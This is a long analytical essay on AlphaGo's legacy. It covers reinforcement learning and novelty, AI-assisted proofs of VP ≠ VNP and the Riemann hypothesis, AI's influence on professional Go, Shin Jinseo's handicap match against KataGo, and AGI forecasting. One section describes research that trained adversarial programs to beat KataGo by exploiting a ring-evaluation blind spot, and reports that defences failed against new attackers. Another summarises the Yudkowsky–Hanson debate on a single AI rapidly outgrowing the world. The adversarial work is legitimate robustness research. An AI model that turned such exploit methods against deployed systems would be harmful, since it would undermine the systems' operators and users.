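#### Why AlphaGo could escape its examples

Yue and colleagues contrast these models with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and kept improving. A language model has to start from what it learned by imitating human text, which makes the training possible but also keeps most of its attempts close to what it already learned.

AlphaGo also started from imitation but still found Move 37, probably because its search used a selection rule that can lead it to try even very improbable moves. R1's training had no comparable search. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 0.16% chance of appearing among 16 answers, and if it doesn't appear, training can't reward it.

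Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. They found the problems that a model could barely solve, or not solve at all, in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they showed the model a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems and then continued with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The experiment shows that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the new ideas may have come from the stronger model, and a model at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

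#### Evidence from agents and longer tasks

The best evidence for new abilities comes from AI agents that carry out several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The base model solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once in 64 attempts, and the trained agent solved 81. On pure mathematics, which the training did not include, both solved 84.

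The agent gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be luck. A comparison with imitation is more convincing. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same training questions, and it solved only 73. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine questions that the imitator could not, and failed only one that the imitator solved.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in agents that search for information. After three rounds of training, an agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. But 16 attempts may be too few to find the base model's limit, since the base models Yue and colleagues tested often outperformed the trained ones only with many more.

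The two sides may be closer than they seem, because making each step more reliable can make a long task possible for the first time. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. The model has learned no new step, but it can now do a task that was practically impossible for it before. Zhai and colleagues explain their result in a similar way. They think training shifted the agent towards strategies that the base model already had, and mainly improved how it used the information it found.

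The policy network gave Move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, so it would have had a 63% chance of playing the move at least once in 10,000 tries. Judged by pass@k with a large enough k, the most famous example of AI going beyond its human examples only made an already possible move more likely. However, the network could not have identified the move as good, and it could never have won a whole game against Lee by lucky guesses.

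The size of the experiments also matters. Yue and colleagues trained for at most 450 steps in the run described above, and the largest base model they tested had 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, for 10,400 steps. Longer training might help or hurt. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell further as training went on, but Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

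A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable on problems they can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of their ability. That fits most of these results, and it would mean that the answer changes as models improve and attempt harder problems.

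### The mathematical proofs of November 2026

The small models in these experiments attempted problems that people had already solved. In November 2026, much stronger models helped solve two of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science.

#### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture compares two similar calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both become sums of an enormous number of terms. There is a well-known shortcut for calculating the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent, so that the number of additions and multiplications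 it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), more than 40 years of work had shown only that the permanent of an m×m table needs on the order of m² log m operations. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's paper followed less than four hours later, with 440,000 lines of Lean.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research version of Claude discovered Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and produced the Lean version, while the company's researchers helped improve the presentation. 张 (2026) writes in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said the work went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

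#### The Riemann hypothesis

Three days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that, working with Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate.

Alpöge played a larger part in this discovery than Anthropic's researchers did in the proof of VP ≠ VNP. By his account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

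*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day. No readable version exists. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026). Go professionals had a milder version of this experience with AlphaGo Zero, whose moves won games for reasons Lee could not follow.

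#### Whether AlphaGo's methods found the proofs

Nobody had written a proof of either statement before, so the models could not have copied one, which settles one part of the argument about novelty. The proofs are much stronger evidence than Move 37 that AI can go beyond human examples, because experts had failed to solve the problems for decades and because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how an opponent responds, as the success of a Go move does.

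The proofs are weaker evidence about where the ability came from. Claude and OpenAI's models learned from human text before any reinforcement learning, and the proofs may combine many steps that the models could already have found separately. Reinforcement learning could then have made the models reliable enough to complete a very long argument, as in the 20-step task.

The most obvious resemblance to AlphaGo is the use of Lean, which accepts or rejects a proof as clearly as a game of Go is won or lost. But Lean can check a proof whatever method produced it. Proofs in Lean also need a check that Go games don't. Experts still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

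In describing the VP ≠ VNP proofs, 张 mentions no tree search, value network or self-play. According to Alpöge, a person chose much of the direction of the Riemann proof, whereas AlphaGo's search chose its own direction. Either company could have used something closer to AlphaGo to train its models or organise the models' work. Unless the companies describe such a method, the proofs are better evidence for Hassabis's belief that AI can discover new things outside games than for his claim that the path to such discoveries began with Move 37.

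## What AI did to human Go

Lee Sedol has compared learning from AI to using an answer sheet, and has said that professionals are playing "human Go" again. Game records offer a way to check these impressions. Professionals have recorded their games for centuries, and free programs can now grade the moves more accurately than any person could.

### Better openings after 2016

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), the marketing researcher Minkyu Shin and colleagues used KataGo to grade almost 5.9 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They studied only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that people had learned most from AI in the opening.

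For each position, KataGo chose its own best move. It then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the player really made. The human move's score was

100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move would have given the player a 52% chance of winning and the human's move gave 49%, the human's move scored 97%.

Shin and colleagues then estimated how the scores changed from year to year, adjusting for who was playing. To their surprise, scores improved little between 1950 and 2016. They rose sharply after strong programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

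Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found a similar improvement in 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals, or 30 moves per game. They compared moves before and after the first public release of a strong program. The release is a better dividing line than the match in Seoul, because professionals could watch AlphaGo in 2016 but not practise with it.

#### New moves and better moves

Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game departed from the earlier games in their records. If the first nine moves had appeared in an earlier game and the tenth made the sequence new, move 10 was that game's "novel move". An earlier novel move meant a higher novelty score. Novelty tends to fall over time because every game adds to the list of known sequences, but it jumped after AI arrived.

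The table shows how the average scores changed, in percentage points. Zero is the average for ordinary moves before AI.

| | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The novel move in each game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AI, departing from known sequences usually cost a player something. Afterwards it cost almost nothing.

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move would add up to about 18 points over the opening, enough to turn an even game into one with a 68% chance of winning. KataGo calculates these percentages assuming strong play from both sides afterwards, so the advantage would be less secure between two people.

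The study's title gives novelty more credit than these figures support. Each game has only one novel move by this definition. The extra improvement in novel moves, about 0.5 points spread over 60 moves, adds less than 0.01 points to the average. Almost all of the improvement came from the other moves. A new move might lead to better moves later in the game, but the comparison doesn't test that.

#### Whether players were only copying

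Players could have improved by memorising AI's moves without understanding them, so Shin and colleagues looked at moves where memory should have helped less. Scores rose even among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's. They also rose between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game had left known sequences, and in replies to opponents who had just deviated from KataGo's recommended moves.

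The researchers tested novelty in a similar way. The jump in novelty remained after they added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to their records and dated them just before 2016, so that sequences copied from those games would no longer count as new.

Given these tests, simple copying probably doesn't explain the whole change, but it could still explain much of it. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, which a player can also memorise. At 60 moves per game, 600,000 moves cover only 10,000 openings, probably far fewer than professionals have examined in private.

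#### What the study cannot show

Strong programs became available to everyone at about the same time, so no comparable group of professionals went without them. The timing makes AI by far the most likely cause of the improvement, but researchers can't rule out other changes in how players trained. Shin and colleagues also say they have not established whether AI made players more inventive and whether that in turn made them better.

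Using KataGo to judge moves creates another problem, because players who practise with a program can learn its mistakes, and the study would count any mistake KataGo shares as a good move. This probably matters little in ordinary openings, where KataGo is far more reliable than people. But the study covers only the first 60 moves, so it doesn't measure how well people now play the rest of the game.

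### Do players now play alike?

*AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, published by MIT Technology Review in early 2026, argues that AI has made top players more alike. According to the article, professionals now try to reproduce AI's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand them, and competing without AI has become practically impossible. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reposted the article under a headline about players "all thinking alike".

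The main supporting figure is for Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, who chooses the same move as AI over 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Live in the Future gives the average for professionals as 28.5%.

However, agreement is weak evidence of copying. Strong players often agree because one move is clearly best, and the best player should agree with a superhuman program more often than others do. In the data Shin and colleagues used, about 40% of all human moves matched KataGo's choice, and most of the years covered came before AI. A figure near 40% can therefore be explained without copying, although the two percentages come from different samples and so don't show that agreement has fallen.

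The rise in novelty doesn't settle whether play has become more varied either, because games can differ from past games and still resemble each other. Suppose professionals use ten openings equally often. Two games chosen at random then have a 10% chance of sharing an opening. If all professionals switch to four new openings, again used equally often, the chance rises to 25%.

Shin and colleagues' measure would partly detect this. A new opening stops counting as novel once it has appeared in a game, so novelty would soon fall again if everyone kept repeating the same four. But the measure is based on the whole sequence of moves, so the same corner pattern counts as new when players reach it in a different order. A better test of sameness would count how often games from the same year share patterns in each corner.

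Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, thinks AI has made openings more flexible. In an interview with Lantz in *Go Lives*, he says that players used to memorise long corner sequences, known as joseki, and play them to the end. AI showed them they could break off at almost any point if another part of the board mattered more. They now learn more about opening principles and fewer exact sequences, though some long ones remain essential. Morse adds that top professionals generally no longer apply most of what they learn from AI when they play each other, which agrees with Lee's remark about human Go.

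Morse says that in commentaries on his world championship games, Shin Jinseo sometimes called KataGo's recommended move a mistake and explained why he preferred another.

Morse worries more about weaker players, who have become too confident that there is a single right move and that the program has shown it to them. He says the game is more enjoyable when players explore, guessing what went wrong and trying something else next time.

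Some players also let AI choose their moves during games. *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, an essay quoted on a programming forum, describes students at a Go school who meant to play normally but got stuck on a difficult move and looked at the program. The school found that they cheated mostly out of curiosity and laziness. Such copying may do more to make amateur games alike than anything professionals do, because cheaters play exactly what the program recommends.

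### Did AI widen the gap between players?

Lee said AI had widened the gap between Go players because the best professionals were better at using it, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). In September he added that players who used to rest or review old games the day before a match now practise with AI until just before they play, as 장 reports.

The clearest support comes from Choi and colleagues, who found that younger professionals improved more than older ones. But this is a gap between generations, which isn't quite what Lee described. Most of the best players are young, so faster learning by the young could widen their lead over older rivals, but it could also help an unknown teenager catch up with a champion.

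Shin Jinseo's lead also fits Lee's claim. Morse considers him the strongest human player in history and more dominant in Go than Magnus Carlsen is in chess. But one exceptional player can't show that the gap has widened throughout the profession, and Go had dominant champions before AI, including Lee. A fuller test would compare move quality before and after 2017 for, say, the top 20 players and those ranked around 200th. Shin and colleagues' main results give the change for professionals as a whole, so they don't show whether the gap widened or narrowed.

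Access to good teaching has almost certainly become more equal. KataGo is free, and volunteers donate computing power to keep training it. It estimates how many points a player is ahead or behind, so a learner can see how many points a mistake loses. Morse says he once would have had to go to Asia to find enough strong players to answer his questions. Now he can try an idea on KataGo at home, see that it loses three points and work out why. Lee may still be right about the results, because people with access to the same teacher can learn at different speeds.

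Free AI programs could help women in particular, if they had fewer chances to study with top professionals, who are mostly men. In 2022 Choi Jeong of South Korea became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jinseo. But Rui Naiwei had won the Guksu, one of South Korea's most important titles, in 2000, long before AI could have helped her. Two outstanding careers can't show whether AI has narrowed the gap between women and men.

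### Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo

On 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo in Seoul, with a head start in each, to mark the tenth anniversary of Lee's match. He lost the first and won the next two. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the head start, the most important condition of the series.

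Shin Jinseo said before the match that beating today's AI on equal terms was impossible (이, 2026, *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*). He thought a three-stone handicap would favour him, and chose two stones because he considered that worth trying. 이 also reports that someone had proposed a game between Shin and AlphaGo when Hassabis visited Seoul in April, but that Google opposed it.

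| Condition | Shin Jinseo | KataGo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | Black in all three games | White in all three games |
| Starting advantage | Two stones on the board before White's first move | Half a point of komi |
| Time | Five hours per game, then one 30-second overtime period | At most 20 seconds per move |
| Computing or thinking during the opponent's turn | Allowed | Switched off |

Komi, White's compensation for moving second, is normally about 7.5 points, so reducing it to half a point also helped Shin Jinseo. Morse values the whole head start at about 18.5 points.

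According to Yonhap, Shin Jinseo began the third game with a 99% chance of winning, which is more than the slight advantage Lantz describes. Such estimates assume both sides play like a strong program. The match therefore tested whether the best human could hold a nearly won position against a much stronger player.

KataGo also wasn't at full strength. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an AI-written news brief, says KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. People who ran the program at home during the match and let it search for longer found different moves in the second game.

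Morse says the organisers had also turned down some of KataGo's settings for handicap games. *KataGo new run* (2020), a forum post from the start of that training, explains how these settings work. In training, one copy of KataGo searches more deeply than its opponent but starts from a worse position, and the network learns that the stronger side does well by playing aggressively. Without these settings, KataGo chooses moves that suit a game against an opponent as strong as itself, but a player 18 points behind a weaker opponent may do better to create complications and wait for mistakes.

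#### The three games

KataGo opened the first game with such an unusual third move that Shin Jinseo suspected it was trying to exploit him. By Morse's account, Shin played too defensively, then started a fight in the centre to make up for it, and lost.

*알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026) reports that Shin Jinseo spent more than a month preparing his strategy for the second game. He chose the flying knife, a long and complicated joseki that fills much of one corner. Filling the board helps the player who is ahead, because the opponent has less room to catch up. Shin had also memorised the right replies, many of them from studying KataGo.

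The plan worked in the opening, but a dangerous fight followed. Shin Jinseo said afterwards that for a while he had thought he was losing (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves and almost five hours. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) calls him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

Shin Jinseo won the third game by 11.5 points, giving up only about seven of the 18.5 points he started with. He gave up some of those on purpose, choosing simple positions that he could judge over slightly better ones that he might misplay. Morse thinks Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games. KataGo was better at judging which of several very different positions was best.

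#### What the result is worth

The professional Choi Cheolhan beat a top program with two stones before Shin Jinseo did. A thread on the Online Go Server forum, *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*, mentions his informal win over KataGo. Professionals also play two-stone games online against FineArt, another leading program. Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90% of them, usually because the human gradually loses the lead through many small errors.

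If Shin Jinseo had also had a 10% chance in each game, he would have won at least two out of three only about 3% of the time:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So he probably did better than a typical professional would. But he had five hours, while players get about a minute per move against FineArt. The result doesn't show how much was due to his skill rather than the extra time and KataGo's reduced settings, and three games are a small sample.

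From the third game, Morse was tempted to imagine that a contest with no handicap stones and no komi would be close, since playing first without komi is worth about seven points, but he immediately added that he didn't really believe it. In such a game, Shin Jinseo couldn't have safely given up points to keep the position simple.

Morse has heard that the sponsors hope to hold the match every year, and that next time they may let KataGo compute during its opponent's turn and use its full handicap settings. A human win under those conditions would be much stronger evidence that the gap is below two stones.

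### A weakness that self-play missed

Morse estimates that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. His reason is that the winner is barely ahead when KataGo plays itself or another top program. But two players who share a blind spot can play close games without noticing it, and KataGo had such a blind spot.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found it by training a program to beat one fixed version of KataGo, as they reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The program received a reward for winning, and could use KataGo's network during its own search to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

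The attacker won by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not by playing better Go in general. It placed a group of stones where KataGo would surround them with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounded the ring from outside and gradually filled the empty points next to it. KataGo kept rating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A human player who counted those empty points would have seen the danger.

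People could learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with Wang and Gleave, won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available to play on the KGS Go Server. In the other game, he captured the ring but still finished behind. *Human games*, the team's page of examples, also shows him beating the same program after giving it nine extra stones.

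An amateur beat a Go program after giving it a nine-stone handicap, so people can still beat the machines. In ordinary play, though, even the best players need a handicap, and a champion who received two stones lost one game in three.

#### How a superhuman program can fail

Training reduced KataGo's average error over the positions in its self-play games. Rings of this kind must have been very rare in those games, so misjudging them badly would have had almost no effect on the average. Self-play would not correct the mistake unless one copy of KataGo happened to capture a ring and both copies learned from the result.

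An average win rate can be misleading. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program wins 99.9% of ordinary games but loses every game with a ring, and that a ring appears in one game out of 10,000. The program will win about 99.89% of its games overall. If an opponent learns to create a ring in 97% of games, the same program will win only about 3%.

Searching ahead only partly solves the problem, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the capture is too many moves away, the search never reaches it, and the network rates every position along the way as safe. People have blind spots too, but they can notice a trick after losing to it once or twice and change how they play, whereas KataGo's network stays the same until someone trains it again.

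#### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers added positions with rings to its training. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, first released in 2024. They trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Best new attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on prepared positions | KataGo practises positions in which it used to misjudge rings | 91% |
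| Repeated attack and defence | An attacker finds a weakness, the defender trains against it, and the cycle repeats | 81% |
| A different network | A transformer replaces the usual convolutional network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none stopped the new ones, and most of the successful new attacks still used rings. Changing the network tested one possible explanation. A convolutional network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, which might make it hard to recognise that distant stones form a loop. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but it had the same weakness, so the type of network can't be the whole cause.

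Morse said in August 2026 that the obvious forms of the attack were "sort of patched" and no longer worked against KataGo. He expects that many other weaknesses exist and that most are harder for people to understand. He finds them uninteresting because more training can remove each one. Shin Jinseo did not use the ring attack in any of his games.

Even if Morse is right that Pelrine's trick now fails, KataGo could still be vulnerable to an attacker trained against its latest version. The version that lost 91% of its games to a new attacker had already been trained on rings. To show that the weakness is gone, researchers would have to repeat Tseng and McLean's test on the current version, give the attacker at least as much computing power, and see the attack fail.

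## Did AlphaGo arrive a decade early, and can it guide forecasts of AGI?

Hassabis opens his anniversary essay by saying that AlphaGo beat a world champion "a decade before many experts thought possible". If experts were ten years too cautious about Go, they might be too cautious about AGI as well. But the claim rests on fewer predictions than "many experts" suggests.

### Who said it would take ten years

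The day before the match in Seoul, Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, reviewed the predictions people were quoting. Wei, in *Notch one more for computers*, quotes an older one from The New York Times. The table includes these and a 2007 prediction by Deep Blue's chief engineer.

| Year | Who | Prediction | Date implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go player, in The New York Times | Perhaps a hundred years, or longer | 2097 or later |
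| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue | A world-champion-level program within ten years | By 2017 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer | Superhuman play in four years | 2015 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone | A win without a handicap in "maybe ten years" | 2024 |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, who led the team that essentially solved a form of poker | Superhuman play in five years at most | By 2020 |

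Only Coulom's prediction fits the decade claimed in Hassabis's essay. Coulom made it less than two years before AlphaGo beat Lee, so by his estimate AlphaGo was about eight years early. He knew as much about Go programs as anyone, but he said he didn't like to make predictions.

Other experts were surprised too. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, published when DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, mentions predictions that such a win was at least ten years away. David Fotland, a veteran Go programmer, called the leap unexpected and unprecedented. But Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of what experts had believed, so nobody can say whether many or few were surprised. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose group built a leading Go program, had already changed his mind by 2014. He told IEEE Spectrum, in *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, that ten years earlier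 he hadn't expected to live to see a program beat the best players, but that he now thought it plausible that one would soon.

Some of these people may have been assuming different levels of effort. Brundage reports that game AI experts at a gathering about a year before the match generally agreed that Go programs would improve faster if Google or another company made a serious effort. Coulom's ten years could have been a good estimate for a field made up mostly of hobbyists and academics.

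Most of the surprise was over before the match with Lee began. On 8 March 2016, forecasters on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 65% and a 64% chance, respectively, of beating him.

### The trend in Go programs' strength

Yamashita came closest by extending the trend in programs' ratings. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year, meaning that each year they needed one fewer handicap stone against the same opponent. Progress was uneven. In one series of challenge matches, the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but it also once went three years without changing.

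The same method gives a date for AlphaGo. In March 2013, Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts a four-stone handicap as a difference in strength of 3.5 stones, which puts Crazy Stone that far below a 9-dan professional. At one stone a year, it would have caught up in the autumn of 2016, six months after the match in Seoul.

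This is a rough calculation from one game, and Ishida was long past his best. Progress had also slowed by 2014, when IEEE Spectrum still gave a four-stone win as the measure of Crazy Stone's strength. Starting the calculation from mid-2014 moves the date to the end of 2017. Lee was stronger than most 9-dan professionals, so a program would have needed longer to catch him. AlphaGo was therefore perhaps one to three years ahead of the trend.

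AlphaGo's arrival seemed so sudden partly because professionals are close together in strength. Computer-go.info's conversion places the weakest professional rank less than three stones below the strongest. A program improving by one stone a year would pass through the whole professional range in under three years, after decades of losing to amateurs. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level.

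### Was it a discontinuity?

A program can arrive only a little early and still be a large jump over the previous best. AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI is likely to develop, measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts (2015) looked for jumps of more than ten years in 38 measures of technology, from the length of bridges to the power of explosives, and 20 of them had at least one. The researchers mostly studied cases where they already suspected such a jump, so these jumps are probably much rarer in general. Chess programs had none between 1984 and 2018.

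AI Impacts' completed studies don't include Go. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group considers the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity but says it has not investigated the claim.

A rough estimate is still possible. Google DeepMind reported that the single-machine version of AlphaGo beat the best other programs even after giving them four free moves, a four-stone handicap. At one stone a year, that is a jump of about four years or more. The version that beat Lee was much stronger, with an Elo rating of 3,739, at least 1,500 points above Crazy Stone. If a stone is worth 100 Elo points, the jump is 15 years, but if a stone is worth 200, it is only seven or eight. Ratings based on games between versions of the same program can also exaggerate the difference. So AlphaGo's jump could be above or below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

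#### How much came from hardware and effort

Brundage argues that hardware accounts for much of the jump. Running on 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo was rated around 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone. On 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, it was rated well over 3,000. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power had typically added around 100 Elo points, with less for each further doubling. Going from one GPU to 280 is about eight doublings, which at 100 points each would add about 800 points, roughly the difference Brundage describes.

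But computing power only helps a program that can use it. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, because the programs had no good way to use them. Crazy Stone didn't use GPUs, while AlphaGo could make good use of hundreds because it relied on neural networks. So some of the gain that seems to come from AlphaGo's hardware came from its design.

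DeepMind also put far more people on the problem than its rivals did. Individuals or pairs had written most of the leading programs, and Brundage counts one or two people on Facebook's, compared with 15 to 20 on AlphaGo. Rivals were already adopting neural networks. Facebook's program improved by two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Without DeepMind, someone else would probably have beaten a top professional within a few years.

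Outsiders saw only finished versions of AlphaGo, so they can't tell how gradually it improved inside DeepMind. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks how many designs DeepMind tried and how strong the second-best one was. If a dozen earlier designs were each a little better than the last, the jump looked sudden mostly because DeepMind was silent between announcements.

### The survey that asked a different question about Go

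AlphaGo had already beaten Lee when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers in May and June 2016. Their well-known paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), reports when the researchers expected AI to reach 32 milestones. The median answer for the milestone labelled "Go" was 17.6 years, or around the end of 2033, which seems like an absurd mistake.

Grace and colleagues asked about efficient learning: when would AI beat the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played"? They gave respondents a rough figure of 50,000 games for Lee's lifetime, against perhaps a hundred million for AlphaGo. Even AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run used 4.9 million games, almost a hundred times the figure for Lee. AlphaGo therefore doesn't show that the 42 people who answered were wrong, and their forecast may still prove right.

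The survey's other answers are a better test, and they include forecasts that were too early and others that were too late. The median for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker was 5.6 years, or early 2022, when robots still could not do it. Respondents expected AI to take 33.8 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, but Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad for school students after nine. They expected AI to take 43.4 years to routinely choose and prove publishable theorems on its own. The proofs of November 2026 meet only part of that description, because people had posed the problems long before, but they came more than 30 years ahead of the median.

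Grace and colleagues also found that small changes in wording mattered a great deal. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. For others, who were asked about every *occupation* instead, the answer was 122 years. The two questions are logically very similar, so the 77-year gap makes forecasts of AGI hard to interpret.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

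In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero restarted a debate about how suddenly AI could overtake people. The debate had begun in 2008 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI system might improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world, a scenario they both called "foom". Hanson expected AI to advance more gradually, with many companies contributing specialised parts and knowledge.

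Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, accepts that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and did not redesign itself. He thinks it still counts against Hanson's view, for three reasons. It got better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. Its design was simple and came from one lab, not from a market full of suppliers. And in two years Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them. He admits he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

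The argument about human knowledge is weaker than it seems, because AlphaGo Master had already made most of the improvement, and its training still started from human games.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one system could outgrow everyone else across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. He considered AlphaGo Zero a welcome addition to the many simple tools that already beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list. But most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, so he thought one more tool, however good, was little evidence that a single system could outgrow the rest. He thought the best evidence would be how complex broadly capable systems turned out to be.

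By that standard, the next few years fit Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. A simple, standard design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs at their own tasks. Hanson had also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks much too long. But today's systems have more parts than GPT-3 had, and Hassabis's recipe for AGI, which includes separate search and specialised tools, partly resembles Hanson's picture.

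Hanson has done better than Yudkowsky on whether one lab would pull far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that others might be unable to copy AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise, but within a year Facebook had released a free program that beat professionals. By 2020 David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street had developed KataGo, which cut the computing needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40, according to Eric Jang's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026). The leading AI companies have also stayed close together. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

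Neither record shows what would happen if AI took over most of the work of improving AI, which was central to Yudkowsky's original argument. AlphaGo Zero got stronger by playing itself, but people designed the training method and decided when to change it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that evidence of unusually large, "lumpy" innovations could change his view.

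### What one surprise says about the next

How much one early success should change a forecast depends on how people came to notice it. Suppose two possibilities seem equally likely at first: experts are much too cautious, and half of all milestones arrive far earlier than experts predict, or experts are about right, and only a tenth do. If someone picks one milestone in advance and it arrives far ahead of schedule, the odds become five to one that experts are too cautious.

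Now suppose that people follow 32 milestones, as Grace and colleagues did, and talk only about the ones that come early. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of at least one early arrival is

1 − 0.9^32 ≈ 0.97

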